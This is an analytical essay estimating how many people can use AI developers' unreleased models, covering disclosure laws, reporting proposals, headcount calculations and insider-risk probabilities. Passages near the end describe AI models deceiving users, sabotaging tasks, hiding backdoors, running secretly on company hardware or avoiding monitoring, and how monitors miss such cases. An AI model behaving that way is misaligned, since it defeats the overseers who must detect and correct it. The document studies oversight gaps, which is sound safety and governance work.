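The Act's definitions may exclude the largest group of users, vendors' annotators. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, and must then publish a transparency report. But the definition leaves out third parties that get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so letting annotators converse with a snapshot would probably not count as deployment, and nor would giving the model to METR. The Act does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that annotators fall outside that too. Giving Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners probably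 would count as deployment, but the transparency report covers intended uses and general restrictions, not the number of users.

Incident reports would not fill this gap. Unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview did not obtain any weights, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report the access under these rules.

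Two other provisions could produce an access count without a new statute. The office can add reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and these could include access counts. From January 2028, it must also send state leaders an annual report, which can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as that does not compromise trade secrets or security. A combined total for all developers might meet that condition.

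Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California may tighten its own. On 18 November, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026). Outside overseers might be able to check who has access to unreleased models, depending on the powers the final law gave them.

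### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Signatories send the European AI Office a Model Report. Delaney and colleagues explain that it must describe every security measure in place and how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop and evaluate other models. Signatories must also protect against insider threats. A company could easily name the teams that have the model when describing its use, but the Code does not require a headcount. The public sees a summary at most, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

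It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that a company never releases. Pistillo writes that the Act's coverage of internal deployment "remains an open question". The argument for coverage is that the Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use". One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models used for real work inside a company, since such models need tools and connections to be useful.

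The main counterarguments rest on two exemptions: one for research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, and one for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that using a model to speed up commercial development would qualify for the second. But they find that the Code requires a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly get the company's general safety framework. The AI Office might therefore receive a Model Report on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Anthropic's Model 2.

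| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Number of people with access | Who receives reports on internal use | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Not required | California Office of Emergency Services | The company's framework |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not required | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The company's framework |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Not required | European AI Office | At most, a summary |

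### Gaps in the rules

In their January 2026 review of these rules, Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively". A company must review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house, but it decides when its use becomes extensive. The number of users could be one test, but it would be a poor one on its own, because 100 researchers running a model as an agent around the clock may be using it more extensively than 3,000 employees who occasionally chat with it.

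The rules also suit products that change only when a new version is released. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day through February. By March it could be far more capable, yet the company may have disclosed nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. Access can change just as quickly. Anthropic added nearly 70 employees a week in the year to September 2026, so a count in one quarterly report could be about 900 people too low by the next.

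Regulators also have few ways to check what companies tell them. Both states ask for summaries but not the evaluation data behind them, and regulators cannot ask who uses a model they do not know exists. New York's disclosure statements will identify developers but not their internal models. California has no such register, but it protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data annotator who noticed a security flaw would probably not qualify for this protection, even though a tip revealed the contractors' access to Mythos Preview.

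### Two proposals for reporting access

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. One is who has access, which covers the approximate number of employees, their seniority and whether access comes in tiers. They argue that the answer would help outsiders judge insider risk and how concentrated control over powerful systems has become.

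A larger group eases the second concern but worsens the first. Knowing people's seniority makes the number easier to interpret, since ten executives would raise different worries than ten junior engineers.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer a standalone report to a section in a system card, which companies usually publish only when they release a model. A standalone report would matter for Model 2, which may never have a system card.

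The access question is not among the four that they would prioritise, which cover:

- the worrying behaviours that a company monitors for and how it would respond
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- safety mitigations
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews

They chose these for their large benefits and their low cost and risk to companies, which suggests they think an access count does worse on at least one of these. Their question also covers only employees, so at Anthropic it would leave out nearly all of the 50,000 people who used the company's feedback platforms.

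Delaney and colleagues do include contractors. Their guide to reporting on internal use sorts the evidence about insider threats into means (what an insider could do with the model), motive and opportunity. Two of the indicators, both under opportunity, are numbers of people with access:

- the approximate number of employees and contractors at each access tier
- the number of employees and contractors who can use versions with weaker safety filters, such as helpful-only models

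They also ask for the criteria that decide who can send requests to the model, who can fine-tune it (train it further) and who can access its weights. This includes the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a count of current models would miss. Other indicators don't measure how many people have access, but cover background checks for high-risk roles, security violations and how many people the company flagged as possible insider risks.

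A company would update its access counts in each quarterly report, even if the model had barely changed, and explain any category of evidence it left out. This goes well beyond what the laws require, but the count would still be incomplete, because a company that uses several similar models need only report on the riskiest. If 300 people could use that one and 2,000 could use a slightly weaker unreleased model, the report might show only the 300.

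The tiers are also coarse. An annotator who chats with a model and an engineer who runs it as an agent could both fall under "API inference access", although the engineer can do far more with it. The tiers would usually leave out evaluators, government testers and partners' staff, because they are neither employees nor contractors.

### Should companies publish the numbers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not publish how many people can use their unreleased models. The closest figure is Anthropic's 50,000, which is only an upper bound for one group.

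Delaney and colleagues warn that a malicious insider could exploit published details of access rules, monitoring and vetting. They note that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into their systems. They therefore want companies to send regulators all their evidence on insider threats, including the access counts, in a confidential annex.

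A company-wide total would reveal much less than those details, since anyone can infer from Anthropic's headcount that thousands of people might have access. Small numbers are more sensitive. If a company published that 12 people could access a model's weights, an attacker who had identified nine would know that three remained.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that details of internal models could alert competitors to a new training run long before release. Access counts for individual models could do the same. If a model's count jumped from 50 to 3,000, competitors might guess that it had passed its first internal tests and was near release. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evidence of a shift towards internal use could lead competitors to speed up their own AI research.

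Publication could create bad incentives too. A company that expects to publish its findings may avoid looking closely at its own practices, and it may use a competitor's weaker practices to excuse its own. A company that reports access counts might also restrict a model to fewer people just to report a smaller number. That would not necessarily be safer, since the small group that first tested Mythos Preview missed its worst behaviour.

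Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can give the public a high-level summary and share the details with regulators and trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use. For example, a company could announce that between 1,000 and 5,000 people, including contractors, can use at least one of its unreleased models, and give the regulator the numbers for each model and access level. A single range for all models would give competitors little warning of a release, but the public could tell whether dozens or thousands of people have access.

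This largely answers the objections to publishing a total. But the number of people with access to weights is better kept confidential, because even "fewer than 20" would show attackers how few targets there are. Anthropic published the 50,000 figure along with an account of the safeguard that had failed, which suggests it did not think a rounded total would help attackers much.

Confidential figures are useful only if regulators can check them. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators can verify sensitive information without making it public, as on-site inspectors do in nuclear power. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify reports on internal models, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because their statements leave a written record. New York's law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties are up to $1 million for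 a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and Anthropic took in $3 million about every 36 minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026.

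## Estimating the total by calculation

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people can use a developer's unreleased models. Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rough calculation, because its headcount and the number of people on its feedback platforms are public. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of the most important numbers are missing.

### The formula

The total is the number of people in each group times the share of them who can use an unreleased model, added up over all groups, less overlaps:

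Total = (N₁ × s₁) + (N₂ × s₂) + … − D

N is the size of a group, such as employees or annotators, and s is the share of its members who can use at least one unreleased model. D removes the extra counts of people with access who belong to more than one group. If 80% of 3,000 employees and all of 1,000 outside testers have access, and 100 of these people are in both groups, the total is 2,400 + 1,000 − 100, or 3,300.

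Every N has to cover the same period. A count for one day includes only annotators who were active that day, while a count for a year also includes employees who left during the year.

The total can be split by access level if each person is counted only at the highest level they have. An engineer who can chat with a model, run it as an agent and copy its weights is then counted once, under weights, and the counts for the four levels add up to the total.

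### Inputs for Anthropic

The annotator figure covers May 2025 to April 2026, so both Anthropic counts below end on 30 April 2026. One covers everyone who had access on that day, and the other covers everyone who had it at any time during the year ending that day.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. At a growth rate that triples the staff in a year, it would have had about 3,350 at the end of April. The same method gives about 2,010 for mid-November 2025, when The Information reported more than 2,000, so the growth rate seems about right. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the cost at $107,000 per worker per month, which also implies about 5,300 workers. But that monthly cost may have been calculated from the headcount in the prospectus, in which case the match is little evidence that the starting figure is right. If annual turnover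 was 15%, about 320 people left in the year to the end of April, so roughly 3,700 worked at Anthropic at some point during that year.

Some of them may not have had access. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* notes that employees of AI companies cannot see all of their employer's proprietary information. The low case therefore counts only technical teams, or 56% of staff. This may be too low, since Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical employees also run Claude agents, though some of those agents may use released models. The middle case counts 80% of staff, and the high case counts everyone.

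The share of annotators who used an unreleased model is almost entirely unknown, so the estimate uses three cases of 5%, 50% and 90%. Estimating how many used one at any given time also requires knowing how long annotators stayed on average. If each exchange took three minutes, the average annotator worked about 133 hours, so an average stay of one month would mean most worked nearly full-time. An average stay of two or three months fits part-time work better, unless the exchanges were much quicker.

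| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees on 30 April 2026 | 3,350 | 3,350 | 3,350 | Inferred |
| Employees at any time in the year | 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | Inferred |
| Share of employees with access | 56% | 80% | 100% | Assumed |
| Annotators over the year | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Reported |
| Average stay of an annotator | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | Assumed |
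| Share of annotators who used an unreleased model | 5% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Partner organisations with Mythos Preview | 50 | 50 | 50 | Reported |
| Users per partner organisation | 5 | 20 | 200 | Assumed |
| Outside testers and early customers, over the year | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Outside testers and early customers, on one day | 30 | 150 | 600 | Assumed |
| Share of these annotators who are also in another group | 10% | 2% | 0% | Assumed |

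The Next Web reports that Anthropic's own teams also work on the feedback infrastructure, so the overlap is above zero in two cases. It is probably small, since vendors vetted the 50,000, which suggests that few were employees.

Only two of the inputs are reported figures, and neither is the share of a group that has access. The calculation also leaves out some groups for which no usable number exists, including the government users of Claude Gov, who could be numerous, and contractors who do work other than annotation for Anthropic. It also excludes members of the public who get a model early through an A/B test.

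### Anthropic's total

Multiplying the inputs gives the following, with rounded figures.

| Group | Year: low | Year: middle | Year: high | One day: low | One day: middle | One day: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,100 | 3,000 | 3,700 | 1,900 | 2,700 | 3,350 |
| Annotators | 2,500 | 25,000 | 45,000 | 230 | 4,500 | 12,300 |
| Partners' staff | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
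| Testers and early customers | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 30 | 150 | 600 |
| Less overlaps | −250 | −500 | 0 | −20 | −90 | 0 |
| Total | 4,700 | 29,000 | 60,700 | 2,390 | 8,260 | 26,250 |

In the middle case, about 29,000 people had access at some point in the year and about 8,300 had it on 30 April. The first figure is 3.5 times the second, almost entirely because of turnover among annotators. Anthropic's staff contributes very little to the difference because few employees left during the year.

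The nearest published figure is the count of 50,000 annotators. It would equal the total only if all the annotators had used an unreleased model and nobody else had, or if the errors happened to cancel. Anthropic's headcount is no better as a substitute, since on 30 April it was about 40% of the middle estimate for that day and 12% of the middle estimate for the year.

The low and high totals assume that every uncertain input is at its extreme at once, which is unlikely. The middle case uses 50% as the share of annotators only because the evidence does not favour a particular number, so it is not a statistical best estimate.

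### Totals by access level

Annotators have access at either the rating level or the conversation level. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, so the split below assumes that 10% could only rate answers. It counts everyone who isn't an annotator at the agent level, which slightly overstates that group because some employees and red-teamers probably only chat with the model.

The number of people with access to weights is a guess of 20, 100 or 500. According to rud.is, two people must approve access to Anthropic's weights, which limits what one employee can do alone but not how many employees can request access. Cloud hosts make the count harder still, because the public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anyone able to copy Fable 5's weights could therefore run Mythos 5.

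| Highest level of access, over the year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 250 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| Conversation | 2,000 | 22,000 | 40,500 |
| Agent | 2,430 | 4,400 | 15,200 |
| Weights | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 4,700 | 29,000 | 60,700 |

In the middle case, five times as many people over the year could only chat with a model as could run it as an agent. On a single day, the two groups are about the same size, roughly 4,000 and 3,800. So most people in the annual total typed prompts into a chat window for a few weeks, while a much smaller group with less turnover could have let the model act on computer systems.

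Partners matter most at the agent level. In the high case, their 10,000 users outnumber Anthropic's own staff by almost three to one. With 3,000 employees and 50 partner organisations, partner users outnumber staff once the average partner has more than 60 users. A large bank could easily have more than that, while a small open-source project would have far fewer.

### When annotators outnumber employees

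Annotators become the larger group when the share of them who have used an unreleased model exceeds this threshold:

Threshold = employees with access ÷ all annotators

The choice of headcount hardly matters, assuming 50,000 annotators and access for all employees. The Information reported about 3,000 employees in May, which gives a threshold of 6%. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) puts the figure at 4,747 for June, which gives 9.5%, and the 5,300 that EconoTimes took from the prospectus gives 10.6%. If some employees had no access, the threshold would be lower.

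The 3,700 people employed at Anthropic in the year the annotators worked equal 7.4% of the 50,000 annotators. Employees would therefore have been the larger group with access to unreleased models only if fewer than 7.4% of annotators had used them. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic needs feedback mainly on the model it is training. Even if it had reserved its unreleased models for the most active tenth of its annotators, those 5,000 people would still have outnumbered the staff.

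The result is much less certain for a single day. If annotators stayed for three months on average, about 13,600 were active on 30 April, and more than 25% of them would need to have been using an unreleased model to outnumber the 3,350 employees. If they stayed for one month on average, about 4,500 were active and the threshold rises to 74%. If they stayed for less than about three weeks on average, employees outnumbered annotators even if every annotator was using an unreleased model.

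Annotators therefore very probably outnumbered employees over the year, and may or may not have done so on a typical day.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Total for the year | Total on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators who used an unreleased model (5% to 90%) | 7,000 to 48,600 | 4,300 to 11,900 |
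| Users per partner organisation (5 to 200) | 28,300 to 38,000 | 7,500 to 17,300 |
| Average stay of an annotator (1 to 3 months) | No effect | 6,100 to 10,500 |
| Share of employees with access (56% to 100%) | 28,100 to 29,700 | 7,400 to 8,900 |
| Testers and early customers | 28,600 to 30,500 | 8,100 to 8,700 |
| Overlaps (10% to none) | 27,000 to 29,500 | 7,900 to 8,400 |

The share of annotators with access affects the annual total most, changing it by more than 40,000, compared with only about 1,600 for the share of employees with access. Outsiders have spent far more effort on employee numbers because companies and data firms publish them.

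An estimate for a single day depends most on the number of users at each partner. Anthropic may not know that number, because partners choose who uses the model. Anthropic can probably work out the annotators' share, though, since it kept the transcripts from its feedback platforms and should be able to tell which model produced each one.

The size of the effect also depends on the date of the count. Partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a count a month earlier would not have included them. By 30 September the staff had grown by about 1,950, which would add about 1,600 people if 80% of the new staff had access. The number of annotators Anthropic used after April is not public.

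The count for a single model could be far smaller than any of these totals. On the first day of a staged rollout like Model 2's, a few percent of employees might have had access to that model, even if nearly all of them could use some other unreleased model.

### OpenAI

For OpenAI, even the number of employees is uncertain. The Financial Times put it at about 4,500 in March 2026, and at its earlier growth rate it would have reached about 6,800 by the end of September. If between half and all employees had access, the employee term is between 2,250 (half of 4,500) and 6,800.

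OpenAI used more than 400 outside testers and experts for GPT-5, and 1,000 seems a reasonable upper value once government evaluators and early customers are included. An unknown number of verified individuals in Trusted Access for Cyber can also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, the cybersecurity version, and this estimate assumes between 500 and 5,000. With staff included, the total is between about 3,200 and 12,800 people, before any annotators. The tester figure is from 2025 and the staff figures are from 2026, so the total is neither a count at a single date nor a cumulative count.

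There is almost no public data for the annotator term. The latest figure for OpenAI is about 1,000 remote contractors hired in the six months to January 2023, and no public source gives the share of its current annotators who work with unreleased models. The only basis for applying Anthropic's figures to OpenAI is that both companies train similar products. The estimate also depends on how those figures are applied. OpenAI would have 50,000 annotators if it had the same number as Anthropic, or between 61,000 and 92,000 if it had the same ratio of about 13.5 annotators to each employee.

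If we assume 50,000 annotators for illustration, with the same 5% to 90% range, OpenAI's total becomes roughly 5,700 to 57,800. The lower end would be too high if OpenAI used far fewer annotators, and the upper end could be too low. If 4,500 OpenAI employees had access, annotators would outnumber them once more than 4,500 annotators had used an unreleased model in the year. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether that many did.

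The estimate for OpenAI would be at least as good as the one for Anthropic if OpenAI disclosed its current headcount, the number of annotators over a stated period, the share of employees with access, and the number of people who received GPT-5.4-Cyber.

### A developer inside a large company

At a developer such as Google DeepMind, the number of employees with access is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people across the parent company have access. If a laboratory has 6,000 people, an assumed figure, and 80% of them have access, that is 4,800 people. If its parent company has 180,000 employees, roughly Alphabet's size, every 1% of the other 174,000 who have access adds 1,740.

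Therefore, once 2.8% of the parent company's other employees can use an unreleased model, they outnumber the laboratory staff who can. A company that gives a new model to the engineers who build its search engine, office software and cloud services could pass that point quickly. If only half the laboratory had access, the employee term would be 3,000. It would be 23,400 if the whole laboratory and a tenth of the other employees had access, and 180,000 if everyone at the parent company did.

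Estimating the other terms more carefully cannot make up for a range that wide. Google's super raters at GlobalLogic would add 2,000 people at most, and the number of annotators at its other suppliers is unknown. A count of the people outside Google DeepMind who can use an unreleased Gemini model would improve the estimate most, and Google could probably produce that count from its access records.

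xAI is also part of a larger company but doesn't fit this pattern. Its in-house annotators are already in the employee term, so adding them as contractors would count them twice. The number of SpaceX employees who can use xAI's models before release is unclear, as is the number of Google engineers who can use Google's.

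## Whether "a small trusted group" describes these users

By the middle estimate, about 29,000 people used at least one of Anthropic's unreleased models in the year to April 2026. Companies let some people use models they consider too dangerous for the public, partly because those users are supposed to be few and trustworthy. That description fits some groups of users well but hardly fits others.

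### Who has made the claim

No major developer appears to have published the full claim that internal use is low-risk because its users are few and trusted, but companies' safety rules do include parts of it.

In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed "restricting access to trusted users" among its ways of containing the risks of possessing a dangerous model. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, but it could keep developing one rated "high". Staff could therefore work with models that OpenAI judged too risky for customers.

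OpenAI's revised rules have a similar gap because they require safeguards during development only for "Critical" models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a model with "High" capability before deployment. If deployment means release to customers, employees could use a High model before its safeguards are ready. However, OpenAI does treat internal use as a risk, since its *Preparedness Framework* has a section on increasing safeguards before internal use.

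Anthropic came close to the claim twice in its February 2026 Risk Report. When customers fine-tune its less capable models, Anthropic normally filters their training data for harmful content. It switches the filter off in a few cases, and only for "especially low risk use cases that involve company personnel". It's not clear whether these are Anthropic's own staff or a customer's, but either way the low risk is linked to who the users are. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that small-scale use of a new model before its safety assessment is complete would not seriously undermine the report's conclusions. That relies on the number of users being small, but also on someone meaningfully overseeing or monitoring anything the model can do in the real world.

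Critics have described the assumption of a small trusted group more fully than the companies have. Kwon and Casper, for example, contrast employees with anonymous users. *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, gives the usual reasoning as "employees are trusted users, the blast radius is contained", and rejects it because internal tools often have broad permissions over a company's systems. The post is about companies in general, so it is evidence only that the assumption is common. METR objected in January 2025 to "treating undeployed AI systems as completely safe".

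Anthropic does not assume in its formal policies that insiders are safe. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, applied deployment safeguards to employees as well as customers. According to Mowshowitz, the current version recommends that the whole industry aim for security that would hold even against malicious insiders with high levels of access.

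### The description at each access level

The table tests size, vetting and accountability separately for Anthropic, the developer with the most evidence.

| Type of access | Is the group small? | Does Anthropic vet its members itself? | Do they answer to Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | No | Rarely | Through a vendor |
| Conversation | No | Rarely | Through a vendor |
| Agent | No, it runs to thousands | Its own staff, but not partners' staff | Its own staff do |
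| Weights | Probably | Its own staff, but not cloud hosts' staff | Its own staff do |
| Helpful-only models, at any level | Probably | Its own staff and probably some testers | Its own staff do |

"A small trusted group" best describes the people with access to model weights. They probably number in the tens or hundreds, and two people must approve access. But Anthropic assessed in February that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Protection against people in this group therefore depends heavily on their trustworthiness. The group may also overlap with other users more than the description suggests. Delaney and colleagues note that employees who use internal models often also have access to weights, training systems and security controls.

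Helpful-only models are also fairly well restricted. Anthropic uses them to measure dangerous abilities, produce training data for its classifiers and simulate users with dangerous knowledge. It does not generally run them in Claude Code or use them for ordinary advice. Outsiders have used them in controlled tests, which probably involved a small number of people. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days questioning versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. In a separate trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and one group could use Claude with its safeguards removed.

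Delaney and colleagues point out that insiders may develop their own helpful-only models. Restricting access to an existing one does not prevent this. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on how companies govern internal use, that some organisations may let staff fine-tune base models, which produces versions that are hard to track. The number of people who could use a helpful-only model may therefore depend on how many can fine-tune, not on how many have permission to use an approved version.

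"Small" is also a reasonable description when a company compares internal use with a general release. More than a billion people use AI, so 29,000 is about one person for every 34,000 public users.

The description fits much less well at the agent level. In September 2026, most of Anthropic's employees had been there for less than a year, and partner companies choose their own users. Anthropic monitors most internal agent use, but mainly for signs that the model is misbehaving. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, the monitors flag a model that violates its user's intentions, deceives the user, weakens the company's security or AI safety more broadly, sabotages its task, or tries to avoid monitoring. They also flag anything that contributes to one of the eight ways Anthropic thinks a model could cause a catastrophe. The monitors might not flag an employee who asked for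 help with something harmful, and got it, unless the request threatened Anthropic or AI safety.

Anthropic plans to extend this to an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI would search logs of all critical development work for concerning behaviour by people as well as models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing this and the related security projects.

Most people at the conversation level are annotators, and "a small trusted group" is wrong about them on all three counts. There are tens of thousands of them, and outside vendors vet and employ them. The same is true at the rating level, though it matters less there.

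### Two official yardsticks

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a small group in AI access, so any standard has to come from another field. EU law defines a small business as one with fewer than 50 employees and a medium-sized business as one with fewer than 250. By this standard, the group with access to a developer's model weights might be small, but none of the groups with wider access would be. The thresholds exist to decide which businesses get support, so they show only how people ordinarily use the word "small".

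US security clearances are a better comparison because they control access to something dangerous. Anthropic notes that millions of people hold Secret or Top Secret clearances. By comparison, 29,000 users of an unreleased model is a small group, at most one or two percent of that number.

The security clearance system relies on substantial vetting, before and after a person gets access, rather than on having few members. It also keeps the most sensitive information on isolated networks. Anthropic relies on this system for Claude Gov, whose users are a large trusted group, since Anthropic offers it without its biological classifiers to as many authorised users as it has capacity to serve.

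Anthropic also exempts some commercial customers from the classifiers after vetting them manually. In February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, almost twice Anthropic's headcount in September. Other exemptions covered a few hundred people. Since November 2025, large organisations have received exemptions for individual employees who demonstrably need them, but Anthropic still reviews security for the organisation as a whole. Most of these people use a publicly available model with a filter switched off, and the model itself still refuses some requests, so it is debatable whether they count as users of unreleased models. But the exemptions do show that Anthropic is willing to trust groups larger than its own staff.

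Work with dangerous pathogens is an even closer parallel. US rules on the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, require an FBI risk assessment of each named person, and approval lasts at most three years. Most annotators go through nothing like this. METR argues that developers of AI that could help build advanced biological weapons should, like pathogen researchers, face strong security requirements before deployment. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney also argue that the industry should learn from security in nuclear and biological research.

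### How risk grows with the size of the group

Suppose that each person with access has the same small probability, p, of being willing to abuse it. If people are independent of one another, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one such person is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for three group sizes, roughly those of a narrowly restricted group, Anthropic's staff in spring 2026, and the annotators on its platforms over the year.

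| Assumed share who would abuse access | 300 people | 3,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |

These rates are illustrative assumptions. Nobody has measured how many people would abuse access to an unreleased model, and the number would depend on what counts as abuse. Some company policies would count using the model to write a novel, and far more than one person in 10,000 might do that.

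A group can be made up almost entirely of honest people and still be a problem. In the middle row, a group of 50,000 would be expected to include five people who would abuse access. The other 49,995 would be trustworthy, and a manager who met a few hundred members would probably find nothing wrong. At that rate, the chance of having at least one abuser passes 50% at about 6,900 people.

Growth alone also raises the risk. Anthropic's staff grew from about 1,770 to 5,300 in the year to September 2026. If one in 10,000 employees, old and new, would abuse access, the chance that the company employed at least one such person rose from 16% to 41%.

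Better vetting can offset a group's size, because the risk depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the chance that each is willing to abuse access. If that chance is one in 10,000 for employees, 50,000 annotators would pose the same risk as 3,000 employees only if the chance for each annotator were about one in 167,000. That is nearly 17 times lower, but the vendors' checks on annotators were weaker than one would expect for staff.

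Assuming that people abuse access independently of one another is a simplification. Someone who gets a job with a vendor in order to misuse a model might bring accomplices, and a vendor with poor screening might admit several such people. If abusers always came in groups of five, and the overall rate stayed at one in 10,000, the chance of finding any among 50,000 people would fall from 99% to about 63%, but any abusers would be working in groups of five. Assuming that everyone is equally likely to abuse access is also too simple, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to apply for jobs that give them access to one.

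The formula also does not measure how much harm would follow. To do damage, an abuser needs skill and must avoid getting caught. A dishonest rater can do very little, while one dishonest person with the weights could give the model to anyone. The 3% for a group of 300 might be more worrying than the 99% for 50,000 if the 300 could copy the weights and the 50,000 could only chat with the model.

If one person in 10,000 is willing to abuse a model, a billion public users would include 100,000 such people, and the 29,000 insiders about three. But insiders may have a more capable model, fewer filters and a connection to the company's own systems, so each of them could do more harm than a public user, who gets a model with the developer's full safeguards. The comparison is a good argument that releasing a model without safeguards would be worse than using it internally, but it doesn't establish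 that the internal risk is low.

### The danger of too few users

Reducing the number of people with access lowers the chance of including a thief or saboteur, but it also gives those who remain more power. METR's concern about a few people deciding in secret how to use powerful AI applies even if all of them have passed background checks, because the danger comes from what they control and the lack of anyone to stop them.

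Stix and colleagues write that a company might share an internal model with all its staff, possibly including contractors, with selected teams, or with only a few individuals, such as the board or the chief executive alone. They write that limiting access to selected teams can reduce the risk from unchecked use but may reduce accountability for what people use the model for. If only a few individuals had access, under strict confidentiality agreements, there would be little or no meaningful oversight.

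One of their examples is about the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. An employee who could set it freely could tell the model always to act in that employee's interest. They compare this with an episode at xAI, in which someone instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders could notice because Grok was a public product. If a handful of people had used such an instruction on a model that nobody else could see, the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

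Stix and colleagues focus on two scenarios. In one, a company loses control of an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals. In the other, a company uses its own models to speed up AI research, pulls far ahead of everyone else and gains power without governments or the public noticing. They also consider a case in which the only users of an internal model are other AI systems. The number of people with access would then be close to zero, but very few people would understand what the model was doing. A leader with a questionable plan ordinarily needs many employees to cooperate, and some may refuse or report it. That obstacle would be much weaker if AI systems did most of the work.

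Anthropic has set a numerical threshold for a related problem, which is too few staff being able to see what a model does. A table in its February report lists claims its safety argument depends on, with examples of changes that could undermine each one unless Anthropic investigated further. One claim is that many forms of monitoring make the model's behaviour visible. That claim would be in doubt if Anthropic deployed a new model in a setting where one of its sabotage pathways clearly applied and "fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility into the model's behavior". The pathways include a model undermining safety research, hiding backdoors in code, or running on the company's computers without anyone's knowledge.

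Anthropic's threshold of 25 people counts those who can see what a model does, whether or not they use it, and it concerns sabotage by the model, not misuse by staff. A company could meet it by giving 25 engineers access to the logs. The threshold is a warning sign, and Anthropic does not claim that 25 people are enough. Still, developers rarely set a minimum number of people who should be involved with a model, and most discussion of access is about a maximum.

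### More eyes and more risk

Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic counts on large numbers of staff to help detect a model running secretly inside the company. Such a model would need computing power, and many employees do work that could lead them to notice unexplained use of AI chips. A moderate number of employees could notice unusually heavy traffic to the model from privileged accounts. Anthropic rates this as only a weak safeguard, and it would be weaker if fewer people were in a position to notice.

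The formula for abuse can also estimate the chance that at least one person notices a fault in a model. The next table assumes that one person in 10,000 would abuse access, that each person has a 10% chance of noticing an obvious fault, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing a rare one. All three rates are illustrative.

| People with access | Includes at least one abuser | Someone notices an obvious fault | Someone notices a rare fault |
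|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 3% | Almost 100% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 26% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A group of 25 people finds obvious faults nearly as well as a group of 3,000, so for those faults the extra people add mostly risk. But a small group is almost useless for finding rare faults, as Anthropic's first test of Mythos Preview suggests. The table makes large groups look somewhat more useful than they are, because people who use a model for similar work tend to notice and miss the same faults.

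A company can get some of the benefit of having many people examine a model's behavior without letting them all use it. Reviewers who read the model's logs see its answers but cannot ask it for anything, so they need only the lowest level of access. Software can also select what reviewers read, as Anthropic's monitoring does, but they then see only what the software passes on. Mowshowitz reports that a second round of automated filtering at Anthropic cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the genuine cases for two types of test.

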